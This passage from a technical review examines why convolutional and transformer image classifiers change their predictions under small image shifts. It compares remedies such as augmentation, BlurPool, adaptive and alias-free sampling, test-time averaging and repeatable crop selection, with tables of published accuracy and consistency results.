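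These results are compatible with the one-pixel failures described earlier. Gunasekar enlarged the canvas to 224 × 224 pixels before feeding it to the network, so a one-pixel shift on the canvas moved the content by about 4.7 pixels in the input, and the test included no smaller shifts. The test also measured average accuracy, not consistency.

### Learning at one position, testing at others

Biscione and Bowers tested whether networks can apply what they have learned about position to new objects. They used the test described earlier, in which a network learns objects at the left edge of a canvas and then has to recognise them elsewhere. The five image sets included handwritten digits, clothing and computer-drawn 3D objects.

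Without earlier training, DenseNet-121 was the only standard network to recognise the objects reliably at new positions in most of the image sets. Biscione and Bowers could not establish why, but suggest it may be because each layer can use information from earlier layers and from the image itself. Full convolution and blurring before subsampling gave VGG16 only a slight advantage.

Every network did better if it had first trained on ImageNet, even though the ImageNet photographs looked nothing like the new objects. For handwritten letters, pretraining raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas from 5%, close to chance, to 84%. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the improvement came from the random crops in ImageNet training, which show objects at many positions. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with simple images placed all over the canvas. After training on letters at all positions and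 then on digits at only one position, VGG16 recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas.

The benefit depended on the order of training. Networks usually kept their invariance if they trained on complex images and then on simple ones, but often lost it in the reverse order. Some lost it even on familiar objects. After training on 3D objects at all positions, networks recognised at least 95% of them, but further training on the same objects at one position lowered this to 80%.

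Such a drop could mean either that the network had never learned a general invariance or that further training had erased it. To find out, Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' representations of objects at different positions, using the measure

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average cosine similarity between representations of the same object at two positions, and U is the average similarity between representations of different objects. A value of 1 means that moving an object leaves its representation unchanged, and 0 means that it changes the representation as much as replacing the object would. Subtracting U matters because an untrained network may represent all objects almost identically, which would make T high even though the network cannot tell objects apart.

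Untrained networks almost always had invariance scores below 0.2. After training on one set of shifted objects, they averaged 0.83 on sets not used in training. The score fell after further training with objects at a single position, so the networks had partly lost the invariance they had learned. This effect is called catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights that an earlier ability depended on.

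Biscione and Bowers then varied where VGG16 saw each letter during training.

| Training positions | Result |
|---|---|
| Two letters in each of nine areas | Recognised each letter only in its own area |
| All letters everywhere except the top-right quarter | Partial recognition in that quarter, varying by letter |
| A–S outside the top-right quarter, T–Z inside it | Recognised letters only where they had appeared |
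| A–Y everywhere, Z only in the top-right quarter | Never recognised Z elsewhere |

In the last arrangement, 25 of the 26 letters appeared everywhere, but the network did not apply what it had learned about them to Z. A likely reason is that Z never appeared outside that quarter, so the network could use position to rule out Z elsewhere without making a training error. In the earlier experiment, the digits were a new task and all appeared at the same position, so position could not help the network tell them apart.

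These experiments qualify the claim that augmentation teaches networks to handle only the images they have seen, because the invariance carried over from letters to digits and from photographs to drawings. But all the new objects were 50 pixels wide and appeared alone on a black background. The tests also measured recognition across large shifts in position, and a network can pass them even if its answer changes at scattered positions. Augmentation can therefore teach invariance that extends to new objects but still fails when an object's size, surroundings or orientation is unfamiliar.

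### Choosing the range of shifts

The range of training shifts should come from the description of expected use, converted to pixels in the network's input. If a detector misplaces its boxes by up to three pixels and the system enlarges each box 6.6 times, objects will move by up to 20 pixels, so the range should cover at least that. Gunasekar's results suggest that a CNN may classify objects correctly at larger shifts than those in its training, but the empty-quarter experiment shows that a builder cannot count on this. A wider range adds little computation, but with crops or padding it removes more of the picture.

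Every class, including rare ones, needs training images that cover the full range of shifts. If the few available photographs of a particular road sign all show it on the right, a network may fail to recognize it on the left, even if the other signs appear in many positions. Any later training on new data should also use shifted images, since training at one position can undo earlier gains. After each round of training, the builder should repeat the shift test on objects of different sizes and on partly hidden ones.

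### Will larger datasets be enough?

Gunasekar suggested that extremely large datasets might be enough to produce robustness, but did not test this. Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks are most stable on typical images gives the idea some support, because a larger dataset shows each kind of object in more places and surroundings, so fewer images in use will be unlike anything in training. Some support also comes from vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than CNNs but can outperform them after training on very large datasets.

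A larger dataset is not necessarily more varied. If 1% of photographs show their main object near the edge, collecting ten times as many photographs from the same sources gives ten times as many such examples, but they still make up only 1% of the training loss. The additional examples should help, but the network still gains little overall accuracy from classifying them correctly.

Newer results suggest that training on more images is not enough to make a classifier robust to shifts. In Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel test, OpenCLIP was no more consistent than ResNet50 despite its two billion training images, and all 17 CLIP models that Chew and colleagues tested in 2026 did worse when objects were off-centre. These models also differ from ResNet50 in architecture and training task, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of data. A fair test would be to train the same network on increasingly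 large samples from one source and measure its consistency each time. Until then, it makes sense to test models on shifted images even if they were trained on very large datasets.

### Shifts and small pixel changes

An attacker can sometimes make a classifier change its answer by altering each pixel's brightness very slightly. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered this way. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found in *Can we have it all?* that robustness to such changes can conflict with robustness to shifts and rotations.

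In one study, networks were trained with random shifts of increasing size, up to half the width of the image, or with increasingly large rotations. As the range grew, the networks became more stable under those movements but easier to fool with small pixel changes. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, making networks less stable under shifts and rotations as the pixel changes used in training grew. The pattern appeared in several architectures and on four image datasets.

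Kamath and colleagues also prove that a conflict is unavoidable in a simplified case. Each input contains one strong clue, which indicates the correct one of two labels with probability p, and many weak clues, which a shift rearranges. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right with probability p. It can do better by combining the weak clues, but an attacker who changes each of them slightly can reverse what they indicate together. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on shifted inputs is at most

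ηp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 95% accurate under attack can be at most 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 45% accurate on shifted inputs. At 90% accuracy under attack, the limit rises to 90%. The theorem therefore allows both accuracies to reach p, but not both to exceed it. Real images need not have the structure the theorem assumes, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the two accuracies conflict in practice.

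Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks against pixel changes did not make them robust to shifts and rotations, and that combining both kinds of change lowered accuracy further. They describe the two kinds of robustness as largely independent. Their results cover worst-case movements within a small range, whereas Kamath and colleagues studied random movements over much larger ranges. The conflict between the two kinds of robustness may therefore be mild for someone building a classifier that only has to handle a few pixels of camera movement.

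Training for robustness to spatial changes and to adversarial pixel changes in separate stages did not work, because the second stage undid much of the first. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by moving each image at random, adding an adversarial pixel change, and gradually making both more severe during training. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition* (2022) also found that alternating between the two kinds of training was critical, but its best joint method matched specialised networks only when the test applied both kinds of change to the same image. If pixel attacks are a realistic threat, it is worth measuring both kinds of robustness after every change to the training. Where such attacks are not a realistic threat, adversarial training may make the classifier less stable under the shifts it will meet in use.

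## Changing the layers that reduce resolution

Training on shifted images makes a network stable mainly on images like those it trained on, while stability built into the layers can extend to unfamiliar images. The simplest way to build it in is to stop subsampling by setting every stride to 1, but this takes much more computation. For VGG13, Zhang puts the computation at 4 times the original for the second block of layers, rising to 256 times for the fifth. The designs below still subsample, but they change which values a layer keeps or process the values first. The network will probably need to be retrained with the new layers, because weights learned with one way of sampling may not work with another.

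### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's method, BlurPool, separates a layer's main operation from its subsampling step and blurs the values between the two.

| Original layer | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Max pooling, stride 2 | Maximum at every position, blur, keep every other value |
| Convolution with stride 2, ReLU | Convolution with stride 1, ReLU, blur, keep every other value |
| Average pooling, stride 2 | Wider blur, keep every other value |

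In the earlier max-pooling example, shifting the signal by one place changed the average output from 0.5 to 1. The table repeats the example with a blur that gives each value a weight of ½ and its two neighbours weights of ¼ each.

| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After the blur | .5 .75 1 .75 .5 .75 1 .75 | .75 1 .75 .5 .75 1 .75 .5 |
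| After subsampling | .5 1 .5 1 | .75 .75 .75 .75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The averages now agree because the blur removes the fast wave that caused the aliasing. That wave alternates between a positive and a negative value of equal size, so the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ cancel it exactly. But the subsampled values still differ, so a later ReLU can make the averages differ again.

Zhang tested blurs two, three and five values wide, with weights in the proportions 1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:4:6:4:1. The table shows the ImageNet results for the widest blur. Consistency here is how often the network gives two random crops of an image the same label.

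| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

For ResNet50, the three blurs raised consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Going from ResNet50 to ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The gain in accuracy is surprising because a blur discards information. Zhang suggests that blurring acts as a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely.

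Most of the inconsistency remains after blurring. The share of image pairs to which ResNet50 gave different labels fell from 10.8% to 8.7%, or by about a fifth. Some of the rest may come from the network's first strided convolution, which Zhang left unblurred because computing it at every position of a full-size image would take too long. Even with blurring, Azulay and Weiss found that about 15% of labels changed on small embedded images.

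Blurring also improves consistency when the network is trained on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 trained on shifted images had a consistency of 96.6% under cyclic shifts, and adding a blur seven values wide raised this to 98.8%. The same blur without shifted training images gave 98.1%. But adding the blur to training on shifted images lowered accuracy on shifted images by 0.6 points. Zhang recommends a width of three or five values, and a stronger blur where stability matters most.

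Two variations on the method did worse. Blurring before taking the maximum, instead of after it, slightly lowered both accuracy and consistency. Letting training adjust the weights of the five-value blur lowered consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%, because ordinary training doesn't directly reward stability. BlurPool slowed the network only slightly, adding between 8.5% and 12.3% to the time per image for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, depending on the blur's width.

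### Choosing the sampling grid from the image

A layer with a stride of 2 could keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values of a signal. Ordinary subsampling always keeps the same set. The adaptive polyphase sampling of Chaman and Dokmanić instead keeps the set with the larger norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

| | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by two |
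|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 1 4 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 4 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 4 2 0 0 |
| Odd places | 0 4 0 0 | 0 1 2 0 | 0 0 4 0 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Even places | 1 2 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 | 0 1 2 0 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Adaptive output | 0 4 0 0 | 0 4 0 0 | 0 0 4 0 |

Ordinary subsampling would keep the odd places each time, so its average output would be 1, then 0.75, then 1. With adaptive subsampling, a cyclic shift by one place swaps the contents of the two sets, so the larger sum moves to the other set and the layer keeps that set instead. The output therefore contains the same values each time, though their positions may change, and the average after later ReLUs does not depend on the shift.

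An image has s² possible grids when the stride is s, so a stride of 2 gives four. The layer adds up the squared values across all its feature maps and uses one grid for all of them. In a ResNet, any subsampling on the connections that skip a block of layers must use the same grid as the main path.

If the network ends in global average pooling, its output is the same for every cyclic shift by whole pixels, even before training. This holds only with circular padding and feature maps whose sides are multiples of the stride. With 30 × 30 images, which produce maps of odd size inside the network, ResNet-18's consistency was 98.1% instead of 100%. Two grids can also tie, but this affected at most 10 of 50,000 images in Chaman and Dokmanić's ImageNet tests.

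The next table compares four versions of ResNet-18, all trained without shifted images. The blur is five values wide.

| Test | Ordinary | Blurred | Adaptive | Adaptive and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cyclic shifts: consistency | 80.4% | 87.9% | 100% | 99.98% |
| ImageNet: accuracy | 64.9% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, crop shifts: consistency | 90.8% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
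| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 91.6% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The ImageNet networks used circular padding, and the CIFAR-10 networks used ordinary zero padding. For the crop shifts, Chaman and Dokmanić added a three-pixel border of zeros to each image and cropped it at random. This removed the guarantee, and adaptive sampling then did no better than the blur. Combining the two worked best.

The gain in accuracy also mostly disappears if training includes shifted images. On CIFAR-10 with cyclic shifts, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained this way reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for one that also had adaptive sampling and a light blur. For ResNet-50, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate. Adaptive sampling still raised consistency from about 98% to 100%, but it increased ResNet-18's time per image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds.

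### Learning which grid to keep

The largest norm is only one possible rule. In Chaman and Dokmanić's tests, choosing the smallest norm gave almost the same accuracy. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, let the network learn its own rule. A small additional network gives each grid k a score f(k), which the layer converts to a probability:

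p(k) = exp f(k) / Σⱼ exp f(j).

After training, the layer keeps the grid with the highest probability. The scoring network applies the same weights to every grid and averages over all positions, so a cyclic shift rearranges the scores without changing them. The layer therefore has the same guarantee as the largest-norm rule. During training, the layer outputs a weighted mixture of the grids, because choosing a single grid would provide no gradient for training. The mixture gradually moves closer to a single grid.

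On ImageNet with cyclic shifts, both rules made ResNet-18 100% consistent. The learned rule raised accuracy from 67.1% to 67.4% without blurring and from 67.6% to 68.5% with a two-value blur. Under ordinary shifts, with blurring in both cases, it raised ResNet-50's consistency from 90.9% to 91.4% but ResNet-101's only from 91.6% to 91.7%. These gains are small, and the more complicated layer made ResNet-101 about 22% slower than blurring alone and gave it 1% more weights.

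A trained network can depend heavily on its sampling rule. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues replaced the learned rule in a ResNet-101 with the largest-norm rule, without retraining, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 0.1%.

### Movement by fractions of a pixel

Adaptive sampling chooses between whole-pixel grids, so its guarantee does not cover an object moving by half a pixel. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) redesigned ConvNeXt to cover such movement as well. It treats each feature map as samples of a smooth curve and ensures that when the image moves, the curve at every layer moves by exactly the same distance, allowing for any change in resolution.

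ReLU prevents this because the frequencies it creates have no upper limit, so no finite grid can represent them all. A polynomial has a limit. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency and adds a constant:

cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ.

The network replaces its usual activation, a smooth relative of ReLU known as GELU, with a polynomial of degree 2, which it applies in four steps:

1. Upsample the feature map to twice as many values in each direction, following the smooth curve.
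2. Replace each value x with a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². Training sets the three coefficients separately for each feature map.
3. Remove all frequencies too high for the original grid.
4. Subsample to the original size.

Suppose a wave repeats every 2.5 pixels. Squaring it produces a wave that repeats every 1.25 pixels. The original grid has too few samples per cycle to represent this new wave, so it would look like a slower one. The finer grid has 2.5 samples per cycle, so the layer represents the wave correctly and the filter can remove it.

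Squaring without the finer grid is not enough. In the earlier example of an ideal blur, one signal was a single 1 and the other was spread over several values. The squares add up to 1 for both signals, but the cubes add up to 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that every whole-number power preserves the sum, but this example contradicts it for cubes. A deep network squares its values again in each block and so produces much higher powers.

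The other layers need changes too. The redesigned network uses circular padding and an ideal low-pass filter before each subsampling step. ConvNeXt rescales the values separately at each pixel, which creates new frequencies, so the redesigned version applies one scale to the whole layer. Finally, ConvNeXt subsamples immediately after its first convolution, so a blur there only blurs the image. That blur lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.0%, but adding an activation before it brought accuracy back to 81.5%.

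The table gives the ImageNet results under cyclic shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 76.6% | 73.7% |
| With adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 100% | 93.2% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

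Adaptive sampling looks fairly good in the half-pixel test partly because any two half-pixel positions along an axis differ by a whole number of pixels. In a test with a wider range of pixel fractions, adaptive sampling had a worst-case accuracy of 76.3%, lower than the ordinary network's 77.8%.

Michaeli and colleagues repeated the test on images with noise, blur and similar corruption. As the corruption grew more severe, the relative loss of accuracy from fractional shifts rose from 5% to as much as 23% in the networks without the guarantee. The alias-free network lost accuracy from the corruption but not from the shifts.

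The main drawback is speed. On the same eight graphics processors, training took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. Michaeli and colleagues expect that more efficient code could greatly reduce the difference in training time.

### An alias-free vision transformer

Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to a vision transformer in 2025. Standard transformers compare every patch with every other patch, generally in a way that breaks equivariance to fractional shifts. Their Alias-Free ViT builds on XCiT, which compares feature channels instead. A channel holds one feature's values at all positions, like a feature map in a CNN.

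The network computes three sets of channels from its input, Q, K and V. For channel i of K and channel j of V, it multiplies the values at each position n and adds up the products:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₙ Kₙᵢ Vₙⱼ.

A cyclic shift moves both channels together, so the same values stay paired and the sum does not change. The network can apply any function to these sums and use the results as weights for mixing the channels of Q. Since the weights stay the same and the channels of Q move with the image, the output also moves with the image. The sums also stay the same under fractional shifts if the channels contain no aliased frequencies.

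Polynomial activations lowered this network's accuracy considerably, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and applied it on an upsampled grid. Some aliasing remains, so consistency is close to, but not exactly, 100%.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| With adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

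The larger XCiT-Small gained less because it was more stable to begin with. Its half-pixel consistency rose from 89.8% to 99.4%, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The alias-free version had higher worst-case accuracy than every other transformer in the comparison under crop shifts and fractional shifts made by bilinear interpolation. Training this version took 487 hours instead of 69.

### Gaussian–Hermite sampling

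*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* proposes a layer that finds the largest value in the feature map and positions a set of smooth curves relative to it. Some of the curves are simple bumps, and others oscillate more. The layer describes the map as a weighted sum of these curves, then rebuilds it at a lower resolution from the smoother ones. If the map shifts cyclically, the largest value and the curves shift with it, so the weights stay the same.

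The theorem covers wrap-around shifts by whole pixels. Unlike the output of an adaptive sampling layer, which can move with the image, this layer's output stays fixed. That suits classification, but a program that locates objects would need to recover their position some other way.

The tests used images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Both the new layer and adaptive sampling gave 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The new layer raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.5% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.1% to 77.9% on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference for ResNet-20. The paper's CIFAR-10 accuracies for ordinary and adaptive networks match, to the second decimal place, those that Chaman and Dokmanić published in 2020. The comparison may therefore mix old and new training runs, which makes a one-point difference less convincing.

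The layer took 2.7 milliseconds per batch, about ten times as long as max pooling and slightly longer than adaptive sampling. The paper gives this running time as the main limitation for large feature maps, so results on small images do not show that the method is practical at 224 × 224 pixels.

### Why cyclic guarantees do not cover a moving camera

When a camera turns, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters, which never happens in a cyclic shift. With adaptive sampling, the new content can change which grid the method chooses for the whole image.

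Take the signal from the adaptive sampling example, 0 1 4 2 0 0 0 0. After a cyclic shift by one place, the layer still outputs 0 4 0 0. Now suppose the camera moves by the same amount and a bright object with a value of 4 enters at the left:

| | Values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4 0 1 4 2 0 0 0 | |
| Odd places | 4 1 2 0 | 21 |
| Even places | 0 4 0 0 | 16 |

The layer now keeps the values at odd positions, so the original object appears as 1 2 instead of 4. One new pixel at the edge has changed how the layer samples an object elsewhere in the frame. In Gaussian–Hermite sampling, a new brightest point could similarly move the centre from which the layer measures everything.

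Alias-free networks involve no such abrupt choices, but new content entering the frame still affects them. It changes the global averages directly, and circular padding makes filters at one edge respond to content at the opposite edge. No architecture can guarantee the same label for every crop shift, because the object may leave the frame.

Real cameras also break the assumptions about fractional shifts. The alias-free guarantee applies to an image whose pixels sample a scene without excessively fine detail. Michaeli and colleagues argue that lenses usually provide the necessary blur, but acknowledge that in-camera processing may destroy equivariance before the image reaches the network. When a camera moves sideways instead of only turning, nearby objects shift further in the image than distant ones, so no single shift describes the change.

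In a few cases, cyclic shifts match changes that occur in real images. Moving an object across a uniform background has the same effect as a cyclic shift, and Michaeli and colleagues give retinal photographs as an example. Turning a 360-degree panoramic camera also produces a horizontal cyclic shift, because the left and right edges of its image meet.

Networks designed for cyclic shifts can also be more robust to other movements. When Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop by up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with circular padding and 2.0 points higher than that of ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling. But Shifman and Weiss showed that one-pixel crop shifts can still change the labels that the alias-free network predicts. A builder should choose between designs by their results under crop shifts, even if one has a perfect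 score under cyclic shifts.

### Shift invariance and attacks on pixels

Making a network more stable under shifts may make it easier to fool with small changes to an image's pixels. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with two images of d pixels each. One has a single pixel of 1 (a white dot), the other has a single pixel of −1 (a black dot), and all other pixels are 0. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive.

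If the dot is always in the same place, the classifier can put all its weight on that pixel. An attacker then has to change the image by a distance of 1 to reach the point where the label changes, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the classifier must give the same label to every cyclic shift, the best it can do is give all pixels equal weight, so only the average brightness matters. The attacker can now darken every pixel of the white-dot image by 1/d, which brings the total to zero. The distance is only

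√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d.

This is 1/28 for a 28 × 28 image and 1/224 for a 224 × 224 image. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer CNN with global average pooling separates these two images in the same way. Ordinary CNNs they trained on the pair were about as easy to fool as the formula predicts.

A shift-invariant classifier can avoid this weakness. For example, a classifier could add the brightest and darkest values in the image and check whether the sum is positive. This classifier would also be unaffected by cyclic shifts, but an attacker would need a change of about 0.71 to fool it, whatever the size of the image. The weakness therefore depends on which invariant rule the network learns.

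In experiments on handwritten digits, Singla and colleagues varied the circular padding in otherwise identical networks. Consistency ranged from under 20% to 98%, and the more consistent networks were easier to fool with pixel changes. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less consistent than newer CNNs but lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger. The same was true of vision transformers compared with ResNets. The digit experiment is better evidence about the effect of shift invariance because the ImageNet networks differ in many other ways.

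An experiment by Singla and colleagues had the opposite result. They built artificial classes from waves of different frequencies and measured the average change needed to fool each network. With 50 training patterns per class, this change was 0.27 for a shift-invariant CNN and 0.13 for a fully connected network. With random patterns, it was 0.03 for the CNN and 0.11 for the fully connected network. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of two fixed waves, so invariance adds little variety to the patterns the classifier must separate. Shifting a random pattern adds far more variety, which can leave less room between the classes.

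Michaeli and colleagues mention Singla and colleagues' result, but they test against a different attacker, who moves the image without altering individual pixels. Their guarantee is useful against that attacker but gives no protection against pixel changes. Singla and colleagues' result agrees with the conflict that Kamath and colleagues found between robustness to movement and robustness to pixel changes, so a builder who expects pixel attacks should test for both after changing the layers too.

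### Choosing a design

BlurPool, combined with training on shifted images, is usually the best design to try first because it improved consistency in every ImageNet network that Zhang tested and adds little computing time. The slower designs are worth considering if predictions still change too often in crop-shift tests. The time comparisons in the table come from different networks and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

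| If the main need is | Consider | Exact guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer label changes with little extra computation | BlurPool, three or five values wide | None | About 10% more time per image |
| Stability under whole-pixel shifts that wrap around | Adaptive sampling, with blurring | Cyclic shifts by whole pixels | About 45% more time per image without blurring |
| Slightly higher accuracy than adaptive sampling | Learnable sampling, with blurring | Cyclic shifts by whole pixels | About 20% more time than blurring alone, plus a more complicated layer |
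| Stability under sub-pixel movement in a CNN | Alias-free ConvNeXt | All cyclic shifts, including ideal fractional ones | Five times the training time, over six times the time per image, and one point of accuracy |
| Stability under sub-pixel movement in a transformer | Alias-Free ViT | None, but about 99% consistency under cyclic shifts | Seven times the training time |
| A layer whose output does not move, for small images | Gaussian–Hermite sampling | Cyclic shifts by whole pixels | About ten times the time of a max-pooling layer |

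## Stabilising a trained model and proving limits on its errors

Most of the remedies described so far involve retraining the network. Someone who has only a trained model can still combine its predictions on several shifted copies of an image, or control which part of the image it receives. With these methods, one can sometimes prove that no shift or change in size within a stated range alters the prediction for a particular image.

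### Averaging over shifted copies

Test-time augmentation runs the classifier on K altered copies x₁, …, x_K of an image and chooses the class k with the highest average probability,

(1/K) Σⱼ pₖ(xⱼ).

*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) describes this as the standard way to improve on the accuracy of a single central crop. According to the paper, random crops and mirror images help at this stage, but very strong alterations may not. The method requires K runs of the network instead of one.

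Averaging makes the answer more stable because neighbouring positions share most of their copies. Suppose the copies are the 81 crops up to four pixels from the centre in each direction. If the camera's view moves sideways by one pixel, 72 of the 81 crops contain the same pixels as before and nine are new. Each class's average can therefore change by at most 9/81, or 0.11, and the gap between two classes by at most 0.22. A class that leads by more than that must keep its lead. This argument requires a fixed set of crops. With random crops, even the same image can get different labels on two runs.

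Engstrom and colleagues tested a majority vote over a classifier's predictions for random copies of an image, each shifted by up to 5% of the image size and rotated by up to 15 degrees. The table compares single predictions with majority votes, on original images and under the worst combination of shift and rotation in their grid.

| Network | Original, single | Original, vote | Worst case, single | Worst case, vote |
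|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, trained with random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), standard training | 99.3% | 98.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% |

Voting worked better when the network had trained on similar copies. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on original images by 12 points, probably because that network had not trained on rotated copies. On the digits, voting even lowered worst-case accuracy. Voting over small shifts alone might do less harm, but this experiment did not test that.

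In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found that averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones, even when it raises overall accuracy. They propose learning how to combine the predictions instead of weighting them equally. Counting corrected and newly misclassified images separately would reveal these new errors, which is especially important in classes where an error is dangerous.

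### Finding the object first

Another option is to classify only the part of the image inside the box that a detector draws around the object. If the box moved exactly with the object, the classifier would receive the same pixels wherever the object stood. But the detector is usually a convolutional network too, with the same weaknesses. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) combined the boxes that one detector, CenterNet, produced for four shifted copies of each image. This raised average precision by 1.0 point, which would not have happened if CenterNet were insensitive to shifts, but it took four times as long.

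As calculated earlier, a one-pixel error in the box around a distant pedestrian can shift the classifier's input by 6.6 pixels. If the detector misses the object, the classifier receives no image of it. Any test of such a system should therefore shift the full camera frame and run both the detector and the classifier, because shifting ready-made boxes leaves out the detector's errors.

### Choosing one crop in a repeatable way

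Shifman and Weiss noticed that the box does not have to fit the object to make the answer stable. It only has to land on the same part of the scene each time. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, has three steps:

1. Calculate a score for every k × k crop of the image, using a fixed function of the pixels inside the crop.
2. Among crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours and do not lie at the edge of the grid of positions, keep the one with the highest score.
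3. Run the classifier on that crop only.

The rule about neighbours matters because a smooth score often keeps rising towards the edge of the image. The highest-scoring crop would then lie at the edge, and a small camera movement would bring one with an even higher score into view.

One of the two scoring functions multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after dividing by a constant. It is not designed to detect objects. The other function uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a region that differs from its surroundings. This function starts with a wide filter and applies narrower ones if no crop stands out from its neighbours.

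An image n pixels wide has m = n − k + 1 crop positions along each axis. Consider all shifts of up to d pixels in each direction. Together, the shifted images contain crops from (m + 2d)² places in the scene, but only (m − 2d)² of those places appear in every shifted image. If the highest-scoring crop of all lies in this shared central area, every shifted image contains it and the method chooses it each time. The classifier then receives identical pixels, so its answer cannot change. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability of this is

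((n − k + 1 − 2d) / (n − k + 1 + 2d))².

With n = 224 and k = 140, m is 85, and the bound is (83/87)² = 91.0% for one-pixel shifts and (67/103)² = 42.3% for shifts of up to nine pixels. Using 83 positions instead of 85 would be more exact, because crops at the edge can never win, but this lowers the one-pixel bound only to 90.8%.

Smaller crops give a better bound and show the classifier less of the picture:

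| Crop size in a 224-pixel image | Bound, 1 pixel | Bound, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.8% | 56.0% |
| 140 | 91.0% | 42.3% |
| 180 | 83.7% | 18.4% |

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the maximum is equally likely to be anywhere. A fixed function puts the highest score for a given image in one place, so the probability can only describe an average over many images and does not guarantee stability for any single one. A function that scores certain content higher could break the assumption if that content tends to lie near the edge.

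In practice, the method did better than the bound, partly because a good classifier often gives two different crops the same label. The table shows results for the random scoring function.

| Model | Accuracy | Worst-case label robustness, 1 pixel | Same, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 98.7% | 89.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
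| OpenCLIP with crop selection | 67.8% | 97.9% | 83.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L with crop selection | 78.1% | 98.3% | 86.2% |

For DINOv2, the share of images whose predicted class some one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.5% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The effect on its representation was larger, as the nearest image stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 94.7% of images, up from 62.4%. Accuracy fell more for ConvNeXt-L, by 5.4 points.

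Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method selects crops of the usual 224 × 224 pixels from a larger image. An image 308 pixels wide would provide the same 85 positions per axis, and so the same bound. The method runs the classifier only once and computes 7,225 scores, which take little computation by comparison.

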